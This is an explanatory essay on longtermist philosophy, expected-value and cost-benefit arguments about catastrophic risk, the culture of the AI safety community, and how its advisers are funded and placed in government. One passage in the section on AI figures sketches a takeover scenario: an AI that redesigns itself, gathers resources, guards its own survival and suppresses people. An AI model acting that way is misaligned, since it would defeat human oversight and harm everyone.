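# Longtermist advisers and their influence on AI and national security policy

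## What longtermism claims and what it asks of governments

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermists think that the right choice today may depend on its effects thousands or even millions of years from now. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, contrast the view with familiar calls to plan decades or perhaps a century ahead for climate change or poverty. Philosophers at Oxford did much of the early work on the idea, which has since spread well beyond philosophy. People who hold the view, or who come from communities where many others do, have advised the US and British governments on artificial intelligence (AI) and national security.

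Much longtermist writing concerns existential risks, which Toby Ord defines in *The Precipice* (2020) as risks that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest case, but Ord also includes a permanent collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia with little or no value. A nuclear war that killed half the world's people would not count as an existential catastrophe if the survivors' descendants rebuilt civilisation, even over thousands of years.

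Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Many longtermists belong to it, though plenty of its members care mainly about global poverty or farm animals. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people on most intellectual tasks. Definitions vary, and some writers instead use the term "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds people in virtually every domain.

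Arguments about longtermist advisers often conflate four things: longtermist ethics, membership of effective altruism, fear of an AI catastrophe, and support for a hard line on China. Longtermist ethics is a view about how much weight the far future should have in a decision. Membership of effective altruism is a social affiliation, which can grow out of other concerns. The interviewer Andy Fitch notes that Ord has played a pivotal role in effective altruism and has advised the UK Prime Minister's Office and Cabinet Office. Yet Giving What We Can, the society Ord created, grew out of his work on global health and poverty. Fear of an AI catastrophe is a forecast, and someone who cares only about the next thirty years can share it. A hard line on China is a judgement about strategy, which longtermist premises don't settle. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) worry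 that an authoritarian country might build superintelligence first, but they also recommend policy work to keep countries cooperating.

### The argument, and how it reaches AI

Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions people face today. They define the far future as everything more than about a century away. Their premises are that future people count, that there may be a vast number of them, and that people alive now can change their prospects.

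Almost everyone accepts that future people count for something. A government that buries nuclear waste in leaking drums wrongs whoever drinks the water in two hundred years. Longtermists need the stronger claim that a person's welfare counts equally whenever she lives. Economists use the term "pure time preference" for discounting welfare only because it comes later. Greaves and MacAskill set this discount rate at zero, and admit that even a modest positive rate would defeat their case. Nearly all moral philosophers agree with a rate of zero, compared with 38 per cent of economists specialising in discounting in a survey that Greaves and MacAskill cite.

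In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) took the premise about numbers to an extreme. If the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains ten trillion stars and each could support ten billion people, then every second of delay in settling it forgoes more than ten trillion possible lives. Bostrom nonetheless concluded that a utilitarian should put safety ahead of faster technological progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, and nothing that people do now could realistically delay settlement by more than years or decades, whereas an existential catastrophe would forfeit all the lives that settlement could support. On his figures, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years.

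That ranking depends on counting it as a loss when possible people never exist. Bostrom also considered a "person-affecting" view, on which only people who exist now or will exist anyway matter. Extinction would then take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive when he wrote, a disaster comparable to world poverty or disease. If some of those people had a chance of living long enough to enjoy what advanced technology might bring, they would also have a reason to want it soon.

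Greaves and MacAskill's argument does not depend on humanity settling space. Their restricted estimate is that 100 trillion people are still to come, assuming humanity lasts about a million years, in line with other mammal species, with ten billion people in each century. In their main estimate, a trillion trillion, they also give some weight to space settlement and conscious digital minds.

The premise about influence is easier to doubt, because the effects of most actions fade or become impossible to trace. Greaves and MacAskill answer with the idea of a persistent state, a condition, such as extinction, that lasts for an extremely long time once the world enters it. An action that changes the odds of entering such a state has effects that do not fade. They then compare what $100 buys in several fields with what it buys when spent on insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life from malaria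 for about $4,000.

| Use of $100 | Lives saved if 100 trillion people are to come | If a billion billion | If a trillion trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets (near-term lives only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

Asteroid detection and pandemic preparedness beat bednets only on the larger estimates of future population. On the restricted estimate, only AI safety does, by a factor of 4,000. Greaves and MacAskill reach the AI figures by assuming that there is at least a 0.1 per cent chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction, and that $1 billion of careful spending would avert 1 per cent of such catastrophes. They concede that there is no hard quantitative evidence to guide such estimates. But even if the money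 averted one catastrophe in 10,000 instead of one in 100, each $100 would still save one life on the restricted estimate, forty times the return on bednets. The figures also date from 2021, when Open Philanthropy (Coefficient Giving since November 2025) was, in their account, the only major foundation with AI risk as a key focus, and spent under $30 million a year on it. As more money enters the field, an extra $100 achieves less.

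The AI figures reflect two fears. In a takeover, an AI system redesigns itself until it far surpasses its makers, gathers resources, guards against threats to its survival, and finally eliminates or permanently suppresses people. In what Greaves and MacAskill call entrenchment, an authoritarian state uses superintelligence to dominate the world, and its leader passes control to an AI successor that never dies and keeps enforcing his ideology. Either future could contain enormous numbers of conscious beings, human or digital. AI risk therefore matters even to people who see no loss in future generations never existing, because large numbers would live anyway and the risk affects how well they live.

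### The expected-value sum

All of this reasoning uses expected value. One multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

For a programme that lowers the chance of a single disaster, the sum shrinks to

benefit = cut in probability × lives at stake × value of a life

If a disaster would kill all 330 million Americans, a programme that cuts its probability by 1 in 1,000 would save 330,000 lives in expectation. US agencies price such lives using the "value of a statistical life", which they estimate from what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their own risk of death. At roughly $10 million a life, the programme is worth $3.3 trillion, counting only people alive today.

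A $10 billion programme that cuts the same probability by 1 in a billion would save a third of a life in expectation, worth $3.3 million, so it fails the test by a factor of about 3,000. If ten trillion future lives are also counted, the programme saves another 10,000 lives in expectation, worth $100 billion, and passes with benefits about ten times its cost.

An official who followed the usual manual would never reach that $100 billion, because US agencies discount future benefits by 2 to 7 per cent a year. At 3 per cent, a life valued at $10 million five hundred years from now is worth less than four dollars today. The $10 million figure also doesn't suit this calculation, because it measures what living people will pay for their own safety.

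### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter written for *Essays on Longtermism*, Shulman and Thornley object to combining longtermist stakes with ordinary government thresholds in this way. They also think longtermists rarely need to do so. They argue that even a government with no interest in future generations should spend far more on preventing catastrophes than the US government does.

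They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and full-scale nuclear war to derive a combined risk of at least 17 per cent over a century, or about 1.85 per cent over a decade. On these figures, the average American has a roughly 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

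Shulman and Thornley next cost a package of prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, steps to make nuclear war less likely, and research on AI safety and governance. They estimate that it would cost under $400 billion over the decade and cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, saving at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, the benefit comes to $1.27 trillion. They then assume that all the spending comes at the start of the decade and all the benefits at the end. Discounted at 7 per cent a year, the benefits are still worth $646 billion, about 80 per cent of which goes to Americans already alive.

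The prices are conservative, but the result depends on the 0.1-point cut in risk, which is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds like ours and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000. The package breaks even if it cuts risk by about 0.06 points, or about 3 per cent of the decade's risk by their numbers. A sceptic who put the risk at a tenth of their figure would need the package to remove a third of it, which is much harder. AI work makes up at most $10 billion of the bill, so showing that the whole package is worth its cost does not show that the AI work is. At the same prices, though, $10 billion of AI work would pay for itself if it cut the decade's risk by about one in 65,000.

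Longtermism changes the answer only in some cases, most clearly for refuges, which are large shelters where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild. Refuges would save few people alive today, so they do badly on an ordinary cost-benefit test, but they might prevent the loss of humanity's entire future. A government with strongly longtermist aims would also buy precautions too expensive to pass that test. It would probably shift money from nuclear risks towards AI and pandemics, because Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5 per cent but the existential risk from nuclear war at only 0.1 per cent.

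Shulman and Thornley expect such extra spending to add little safety, because the most effective measures already pass the ordinary test and each measure reduces the benefit of the others. Suppose engineered pathogens pose a 1 per cent existential risk, safer research would halve the chance of an outbreak, and early detection would halve the chance that an outbreak would become an existential catastrophe. Either measure alone would reduce the risk by half a percentage point, but adding the second would reduce it by only another quarter of a point.

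They also doubt that any democracy could sustain a strongly longtermist policy, since it would justify cutting Social Security, medical care and parks for minuscule reductions in risk. So they want longtermists to commit to the ordinary test in politics, in private lobbying as well as in public. They think longtermists who want refuges should persuade citizens to want them too; five dollars a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion. The commitment is partly meant to reassure people who regard longtermist values as unrepresentative and may fear what longtermists would do with government power.

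If Shulman and Thornley are right, a recommendation to fund AI safety research does not show whether an adviser is a longtermist, because someone who cared only about living Americans could make the same recommendation. A plan for refuges, or a willingness to impose heavy burdens now for a very small reduction in risk, would be better evidence of longtermism.

### Objections and replies

Greaves and MacAskill name the weakest points in their own case: the cost-effectiveness numbers, "cluelessness" and "fanaticism".

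Cluelessness is the worry that nobody can tell, even roughly, which actions improve the far future. A trip to the shops can change who meets whom, and so who is born centuries later, but nobody has reason to expect those effects to be good rather than bad, so they cancel out in an estimate of expected value. A more troubling problem is that people may be unaware of whole considerations. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have backed the violent spread of Christianity and never thought of hastening the scientific revolution. They reply that people can only act reasonably on what they know, and that work intended to make AI safer is more likely to succeed than to backfire. They also give an example of assumptions under which spending on AI safety would do less good than spending on bednets: only 100 trillion future people, a 0.001 per cent chance of an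 AI catastrophe, and $1 billion that removes only 0.001 per cent of that chance. They call this combination unreasonable, but acknowledge that the point is contentious.

The reply applies better to laboratory research than to statecraft. Shulman and Thornley warn that rival nations may cut corners in a race to build AGI. A policy that speeds up one country's work to keep it ahead of another could therefore raise the risk its supporters hope to lower. When it is unclear whether a policy would raise or lower the risk, a larger future only increases the harm a mistake could do.

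Fanaticism means preferring a tiny chance of an enormous benefit to a smaller but certain one, as maximising expected value can require. Given a choice between saving 1,000 people for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (a million trillion), an expected-value maximiser takes the gamble because its expected value is a thousand times greater, even though it will almost certainly save no one and the 1,000 will die. Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail, but they answer that the alternatives look bad too. In a series of gambles, each with slightly worse odds than the last and a far bigger prize, anyone who accepts the sure thing and refuses the final long shot must at some point turn down an arbitrarily large increase in the prize because of an arbitrarily small drop in the odds.

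Their second answer, which matters more for governments, is that the probabilities are not so small. They estimate that $1 billion of AI spending has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting catastrophe, and people sensibly wear cycle helmets against risks of one in a million. A donor who gives $10,000 to the same effort shifts the odds by one in ten billion, which is too small to compare with everyday risks. The objection is therefore stronger against private giving than against public budgets, though it would still apply to a programme like the $10 billion one above, with its one-in-a-billion effect.

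David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, attacks the size of the prize. Longtermists tend to stress that existential risk is high and infer that reducing it is enormously valuable. In *High Risk, Low Reward* he argues that high risk, if it continues, has the opposite effect, because a humanity that survives this century will probably perish in one of the next few. Let r be the chance of extinction in every century and v the value of each century that humanity survives. The expected value of the future is then

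v(1 − r) / r

If the risk per century, r, is 20 per cent, the future is worth four centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18 per cent, without changing the risk in later centuries, raises that to 4.1 centuries. If r is 1 per cent, the future is worth 99 centuries, and the same proportional cut also adds 0.1 centuries. Even eliminating this century's risk would add at most one century of value.

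The astronomical figures return if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent this century and then nil for a million years. Cutting it to 18 per cent would add 200 centuries to humanity's expected future. Ord's *The Precipice* describes a temporary danger of this kind. Humanity's power, in his account, has outgrown its wisdom, and over the next few centuries it faces a test that it will either pass or fail. He is hopeful because human action causes the greatest risks and so can address them. That is a reason to think the danger could fall, but the longtermist calculation requires it to fall a long way and stay low. Shulman and Thornley's calculation needs no such assumption, because it counts only deaths in the coming decade.

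Philosophers also disagree about how many decisions longtermism applies to. Thorstad (2021), in *The scope of longtermism*, suggests that it may hold in fewer decisions than many longtermists suppose. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, distinguish the standard case, which covers a small set of risks and choices, from a more ambitious view in which the far future determines nearly every choice. A minister can accept the argument for asteroid detection without taking a longtermist position on trade.

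One objection to longtermism is that a government may owe its present citizens things it has no right to trade away, even for a policy that does the most good in total. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* makes a popular version of this objection, arguing that longtermism requires sacrifices now because resources are finite. Greaves and MacAskill reply that high enough stakes override ordinary entitlements, as they do in wartime. They rule out atrocities in the name of the future, but think rich societies are nowhere near any plausible limit on what morality can demand.

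Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, denies that high stakes create a duty to act. He draws partly on the non-identity problem: a policy that reshapes the distant future also changes who will live in it, so it is hard to find anyone whom inaction would leave worse off. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, argues that the doctrine conflicts with a range of theories on which many small benefits cannot add up to outweigh a large loss to one person. Greaves and MacAskill reply that both arguments prove too much. Most of the damage from climate change will fall on people not yet born, whose identities depend on climate policy, yet governments plainly ought to act on it. They concede that their reply has a gap, because in their examples nobody gives up the chance to save many identifiable people. A government that moved money from malaria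 to AI safety might be giving up that chance.

### The reforms longtermists have proposed

Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, think the case for longtermism may be stronger for institutions than for individuals. They use "institutional longtermism" for the view that very long-term effects should weigh significantly when people evaluate institutions. John and MacAskill, in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, propose reforms along these lines. They observe that governments spend over $25 trillion a year, while elected officials usually look only two to five years ahead. They blame this short horizon on poor information about the future, impatience and partiality towards people alive today, and above all the incentives that elections and short budget windows create.

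John and MacAskill consider three of their proposals modest enough to start at once. Research institutes inside government would report on long-term trends and the expected effects of policy. The United States once had a similar body, the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced 750 studies between 1972 and 1995, before Congress closed it. Futures assemblies of 50 to 250 citizens, chosen by lot and well paid, would advise on behalf of future generations for terms of about two years. John and MacAskill cite Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, whose deliberations led to the referendum that lifted the constitutional ban on abortion. The Irish case shows that a randomly chosen body can influence a government, though on a question that mattered intensely to voters at the time.

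Posterity impact statements would extend the environmental impact statement to any legislation with significant effects beyond the usual two to four years. Lord Bird introduced a bill in the House of Lords with a version that had a horizon of at least 25 years. John and MacAskill would prefer no end date and a zero rate of pure time preference, which would make a contested premise of the longtermist argument part of official procedure. In a stricter version, legislators would pay an insurance premium against the damage their bills might do.

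The fourth proposal is an upper house of parliament devoted to future generations, with the power to block legislation. Its members' pensions would depend on how well their decisions had turned out decades later, judged against agreed targets or by their successors. Whoever wrote the targets would have great influence, and John and MacAskill call the scheme speculative. They have a practical reason to start small, since Hungary and Israel both created powerful commissioners for future generations and neither office lasted in that form for more than about five years. They would reserve no places for longtermists in any of the new bodies. Professional associations might choose the institutes' researchers, and a lottery would fill the assemblies and the upper house.

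## How future advisers come to share a view of AI risk

Officials often have to decide technical questions they cannot judge themselves, so they turn to experts, who may already have formed a view together. Political scientists call such a group an epistemic community. Haas (1992), introducing a journal issue on the idea, gave the standard definition: a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge about it. Members may come from different disciplines, but they share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a common policy project. Another article in the issue covered the American arms control experts behind the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

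Haas thought uncertainty gave these communities a chance to influence policy. Uncertain officials want to know how a process works and what an action would probably lead to. Experts have to interpret what they know to answer, so their advice reflects the community's "own broader worldview". Advice on advanced AI requires a lot of interpretation, because an AI takeover has never happened.

People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing severe harm, fit Haas's description fairly well. Many give great weight to preventing an existential catastrophe and believe that a capable enough system might pursue goals its makers never intended. They treat forecasts and long chains of argument as evidence, and they want governments to prepare.

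In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Cross (2013) suggested that more cohesive epistemic communities have more influence. She also argued that they lose authority with the officials they advise if their policy goals don't come from their expert knowledge. She classed groups that rely on shared ideals as advocacy networks. Longtermist advisers can fit either description. An adviser who recommends safety tests because AI systems behave unpredictably is drawing on expertise, but one whose proposal only makes sense if trillions of future people count is closer to an advocate.

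Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, took from Cross's work five conditions that make an epistemic community more persuasive:

- The issue is uncertain and prominent.
- The experts can reach decision-makers and understand them.
- The field has respected numbers, involves technical systems, and suits the norms of existing institutions.
- The experts get involved early, or while officials still treat the question as a technical one.
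- They are credible, and more united than their rivals.

Belfield, who worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, judged that all five conditions broadly held for AI researchers between 2013 and 2019. He included engineers, students and campaigners along with AI researchers in general, and his examples include Google employees protesting against a Pentagon contract. He did not test whether longtermists in particular met the conditions.

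One of Belfield's cases is the campaign against autonomous weapons, whose open letter 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed by 2020. The campaign got the subject onto the international agenda but did not win a ban. Belfield thought its appeal might remain limited because it lacked data on the harm from weapons not yet in use. People warning of an AI takeover have even less data on harm, so they might struggle for the same reason.

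### The culture of AI safety

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton did a qualitative study of how people in AI safety come to think alike. *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024) uses "epistemic culture" to mean the shared habits by which a group produces knowledge and decides what to believe. Ahmed told the philosophy podcast Overthink (*Episode 101*) that they began with the FTX Future Fund, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's grant-making fund, before his company collapsed. They looked at grant recipients' disciplines, institutions and reading. The summary of her talk at CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, also describes a companion study of people working on alignment, or getting AI systems to act in line with human values.

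A sample drawn from one donor's grants may make the field look more unified than it is, because the donor chose recipients whose ideas he liked.

Ahmed and colleagues trace the origins of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety. Oxford philosophers did much to develop the first two. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, modern alignment research grew from the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000 and wrote about AI systems that improve themselves. Ahmed and colleagues argue that people drawn to these ideas have merged into a single epistemic community, and describe four mechanisms that sustain it.

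Online community-building includes careers advice and web forums. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours ranks problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are, and lists jobs that it thinks will help with them. Ahmed recalled seeing jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the British government among those it recommended for reducing AI risk. Students who follow its advice also take in its ranking of problems. Newcomers tend to read the same books too, including Ord's *The Precipice* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

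*AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) describes forecasting AI capabilities over various time horizons as a common feature of safety research. Forecasts supply the numbers that Belfield's third condition requires, though officials may not respect them as much as measurements. They also affect which policies look sensible, since someone who expects AGI in three years has little use for a reform that takes ten.

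The third mechanism is research. Ahmed described people posting work on forums without peer review and building on one another's results very quickly. The fourth is prize competitions. The sponsor chooses the question and appoints the judges, so entrants have a reason to learn what the community considers a good answer.

Ahmed is a critic of the field, and in the podcast she called the interest in it "hype". The paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) reports that the issue's editors think a few industrialists constrain what computer scientists can publish. These views are a reason to be cautious about the claim that the community is gaining influence over debates about AI. They don't undermine the description of the four mechanisms, most of which anyone can check online.

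Ahmed and colleagues show that members of the AI safety community work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, and can therefore contribute to debates about AI. Showing that they changed a policy would require knowing what officials would have done without them. The studies in Haas's volume tried to answer this question for expert communities by comparing policymakers' beliefs over time, and by comparing countries where a community was active with countries where it was not. Such a comparison requires first deciding who belongs to the community, and Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Community Exists But Its Impact Is Uncertain* argues that the AI safety community is too fluid to define precisely.

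Shared vocabulary is poor evidence too. Wang points out in *Contesting AI Safety* (2024) that "safety" covered discrimination and bias in the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, but referred mainly to mass casualties and major financial damage in a California bill two years later. An official who speaks of AI safety may have picked up the term from people concerned with either set of harms.

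### Who works with whom

The Blueprint shares the concerns of AI ethics, a neighbouring field that studies present harms such as bias in hiring software. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how far apart AI safety and AI ethics are. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and had a language model discard irrelevant matches. Of the 6,442 papers left, only 609 contained terms from both lists.

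They then linked authors who had written papers together, keeping the 4,564 with at least two papers in the set, and labelled each as a safety or ethics author by the balance of terms in those papers. They measured homophily, the tendency to work with similar people, as the share of links between authors in the same field, which was 83.1 per cent. Their separate rates for each field imply that of every 100 links, about 47 joined two safety authors, 36 joined two ethics authors, and 17 joined authors from different fields. If authors chose co-authors without regard to field, about half the links would be between fields.

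The few routes between the fields run through a small number of people, with the best-connected 1 per cent of authors on 58 per cent of the shortest paths from one field to the other. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 53 per cent, so most of this dependence on hubs has little to do with the split between the fields. They could connect 16.9 per cent of pairs of safety and ethics authors in five steps or fewer, compared with 21.5 per cent under shuffled labels, a real but modest gap.

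The figure of 83.1 per cent probably overstates the separation. Half of the repeat authors had used terms from both lists, so many people in each camp have worked on both subjects. Authors also get their labels from their papers, so two people who write together tend to get the same label automatically, and shuffling the labels does not correct for this. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints and forum posts, where much AI safety work appears first, and they did not look at who advises governments.

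In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the subjects of 3,550 papers. Ethics researchers concentrated on injustice and tangible harms, and safety researchers on anticipating risks from capabilities AI systems may develop. Both groups worried about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also warn against assuming that everyone in AI safety is a committed longtermist.

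Based on these studies, an adviser who trained in AI safety has probably worked with relatively few ethics researchers. Such an adviser may think of a future system that escapes control before thinking of one that wrongly denies someone a job.

### Who belongs to effective altruism

The membership of effective altruism is better documented than that of AI safety. The 2024 EA Survey had 2,078 respondents, with a median age of 31. About 69 per cent were men and 26 per cent women, and 75 per cent were white. Seventy per cent leaned left, 12 per cent were in the centre, 7 per cent were libertarian and under 5 per cent leaned right. Of those who named a university, about 30 per cent had attended one ranked in the top 25.

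Nobody knows how well these respondents represent the movement, because there is no full list of members to compare them with. The survey's organisers suspect that less committed people are less likely to answer. Participation has also fallen, from 3,245 people answering the question about gender in 2022 to 1,916 in 2024.

Advisers are a small and unusual part of this population, and many people who advise governments on AI have never belonged to it. Among the highly engaged respondents, 12.8 per cent named government and policy as their main career strategy, compared with 7.2 per cent of the less engaged. Members who go into policy therefore come disproportionately from the highly engaged group. The age and sex figures may roughly apply to them. The figures on politics probably apply least well, because politicians choose their own advisers, and a Republican senator is unlikely to hire people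 whose politics are typical of a movement that leans so far left.

Attending the movement's events doesn't show that someone accepts its doctrines. Ahmed said that not everyone she interviewed identified as an effective altruist or believed in longtermism. She had also met people wearing the movement's branded clothing who told her they just liked the community.

### Joining and changing

A group can come to share a view through selection, when people who already agree are the ones who join, or through socialisation, when people change their minds after joining.

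There is more direct evidence of selection. Ahmed and her colleagues found that recruits came mainly from computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. Many started with the blogs and books. People who dismiss the arguments presumably stop reading and never apply.

Gatekeepers then choose among those who remain. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and that it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. To join the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, a researcher must win the trust of existing members, and a job in the field is not enough. Alex Altair, who recently vetted applicants for his own research team, said it was much easier to take on someone he already knew. None of these gatekeepers needs to ask about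 beliefs, but people who have spent years in the same forums are likely to have similar ones.

The evidence for socialisation comes mostly from insiders. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that people may join a reading group, skim the texts, and leave believing the conclusions without understanding the arguments. Some may do so even after noticing that they are confused. The interviewer behind *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked experts to answer from their own picture of the world rather than defer to others, which suggests that deference is a familiar habit even among experts.

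The EA Survey has followed some respondents over time, which is the right kind of evidence, though it tracked their politics rather than their views on AI. Of the 228 left-wing respondents from 2022 whom the organisers could identify again in 2024, 61 had moved to the centre left, so some members do change their views. But those 228 were less than a quarter of the left-wing respondents from 2022, and without a comparison group of outsiders, the survey cannot show whether the community caused the change.

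The survey also covers how members rank causes and how those rankings relate to engagement with the movement (Ballan, *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*). A link between engagement and concern about AI could mean that involvement makes people worry about AI, or that people who already worry get more involved. A better test would be to survey applicants to a programme such as MATS before the course and a year later, and compare those who got in with those who narrowly missed a place. Until someone does that, selection is the safer explanation for most of the agreement, and the size of any further effect from socialisation is unknown.

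### Insularity and neglect

Transformer argues that AI safety has become too closed. Researchers and their funders live in the same few places and often share offices, friends and homes, so they may mistake groupthink for truth. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funds much of the field, so the criticism comes from within the same network. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities give for not publishing in the usual machine-learning venues, including that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

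Krueger also told Transformer that, until quite recently, most academics regarded alignment and the people worried about existential risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared the suspicion to what people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Federal funding agencies had little interest in funding the work, so researchers went to donors who already took the risk seriously, many of whom had ties to effective altruism. The field still had no independent conference in 2021, according to *AI Development for the Public Interest*. Its members built their own forums, training programmes and sources of money partly because universities and governments offered so little support.

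Speed was another reason. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he likened to three years in other fields.

The neglect of AI safety explains well how the community began, but it is a weaker defence of the community's insularity now. Saphra calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" among students. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023, as national institutes in Britain, Canada and elsewhere started to fund research. Ahmed makes a similar point about 80,000 Hours, which once recommended AI safety partly because so few people worked on it.

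AI safety researchers retain some habits from the years when their field was neglected, including a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that researchers publish the materials behind their results and disclose how they tried to break their own systems. Outsiders could then challenge a claim without first winning the trust of the people who made it.

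## How advisers reach government and who pays for them

People who worry about advanced AI reach government by three main routes. Some work in a congressional office or federal agency on a fellowship that a nonprofit pays for. Some join the government on loan from a university, and others write studies at think tanks for officials to read. How much a funder can influence their advice depends on who picks them, who pays their salary and who assigns their work.

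On all three routes, much of the money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. They launched the foundation Good Ventures in 2011, and Open Philanthropy began as the vehicle for its giving, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models by October 2023. Now called Coefficient Giving, it made about $840 million in grants in 2025. Nearly $490 million of that went to long-term and existential risk, mostly AI safety, compared with about $150 million for global health and development, according to Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026). These totals include technical research, so they overstate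 what Coefficient Giving spends on advice to governments.

### Fellowships

In January 2022 Open Philanthropy awarded $2,869,940 for the first class of its Technology Policy Fellowship, which placed 15 people in the Washington area. That comes to about $191,000 a fellow, including the cost of running the programme. The grants went to the fellows and to some of their hosts (Open Philanthropy, 2022). Ten fellows worked on AI and five on biosecurity. Ten of the 15 went to think tanks, three to executive agencies, including the Pentagon's policy office, and two to the Senate.

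Three of the 15 had worked at centres that study existential or long-term risks, according to the biographies that Open Philanthropy published. Another three had worked on bias, fairness or ethics in AI. One came from the chipmaker Nvidia, and another was a lawyer who specialised in nonproliferation. Work history doesn't establish what a person believes, but the class does not appear to have been recruited from a single school of thought.

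Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist, ran the fellowship. He had helped launch Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank. There he found it risky to hire people who knew the technology but had no policy experience. In an interview for The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he said that Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder, agreed to incubate the fellowship because he had no nonprofit of his own, and that he ran it independently. After one round he moved it into a new organisation, the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

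Horizon chooses the candidates and trains them part-time for about ten weeks, mostly online. They learn how the policy world works and practise writing for policymakers. They then talk to possible hosts, and a placement goes ahead only if both sides want it. Horizon pays the fellow, who works full-time for the host. The fellow and host decide together what the work will be. Zwetsloot's examples ranged from auditing AI tools for equity to studying Russian biotechnology. One early fellow helped run the government's programme of free Covid tests and masks.

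Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment written for donors, reports that all of Horizon's more than 50 fellows found placements. Every fellow who had finished was still working in policy or public service, though Founders Pledge thought it too early to judge the effect on their careers. In Congress, Horizon has placed nine fellows with Republicans and six with Democrats, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Effective altruists lean heavily to the left, so Republican offices evidently value these fellows for something other than the movement's politics. Other hosts include the White House, the Department of Commerce and the Department of War (the Pentagon), according to a 2026 job notice from Rutgers.

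Most Horizon fellows earned $105,000 a year in 2023. For fellowships starting in summer 2027, most fellows will earn $130,000, junior fellows $78,000 and senior fellows at least $190,000, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Horizon also runs a Career Accelerator, which offers people who want to move into AI policy mentoring, introductions to hiring managers and up to $100,000 each in career funding, according to the La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026).

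Zwetsloot says donors have no say in any of this. Horizon turns down money from anyone who seems to be giving to influence specific policies. It told the Washington Examiner that "we do not take or advance particular policy positions" and that host organisations direct the fellows' work. It also says it does not screen candidates for ideology.

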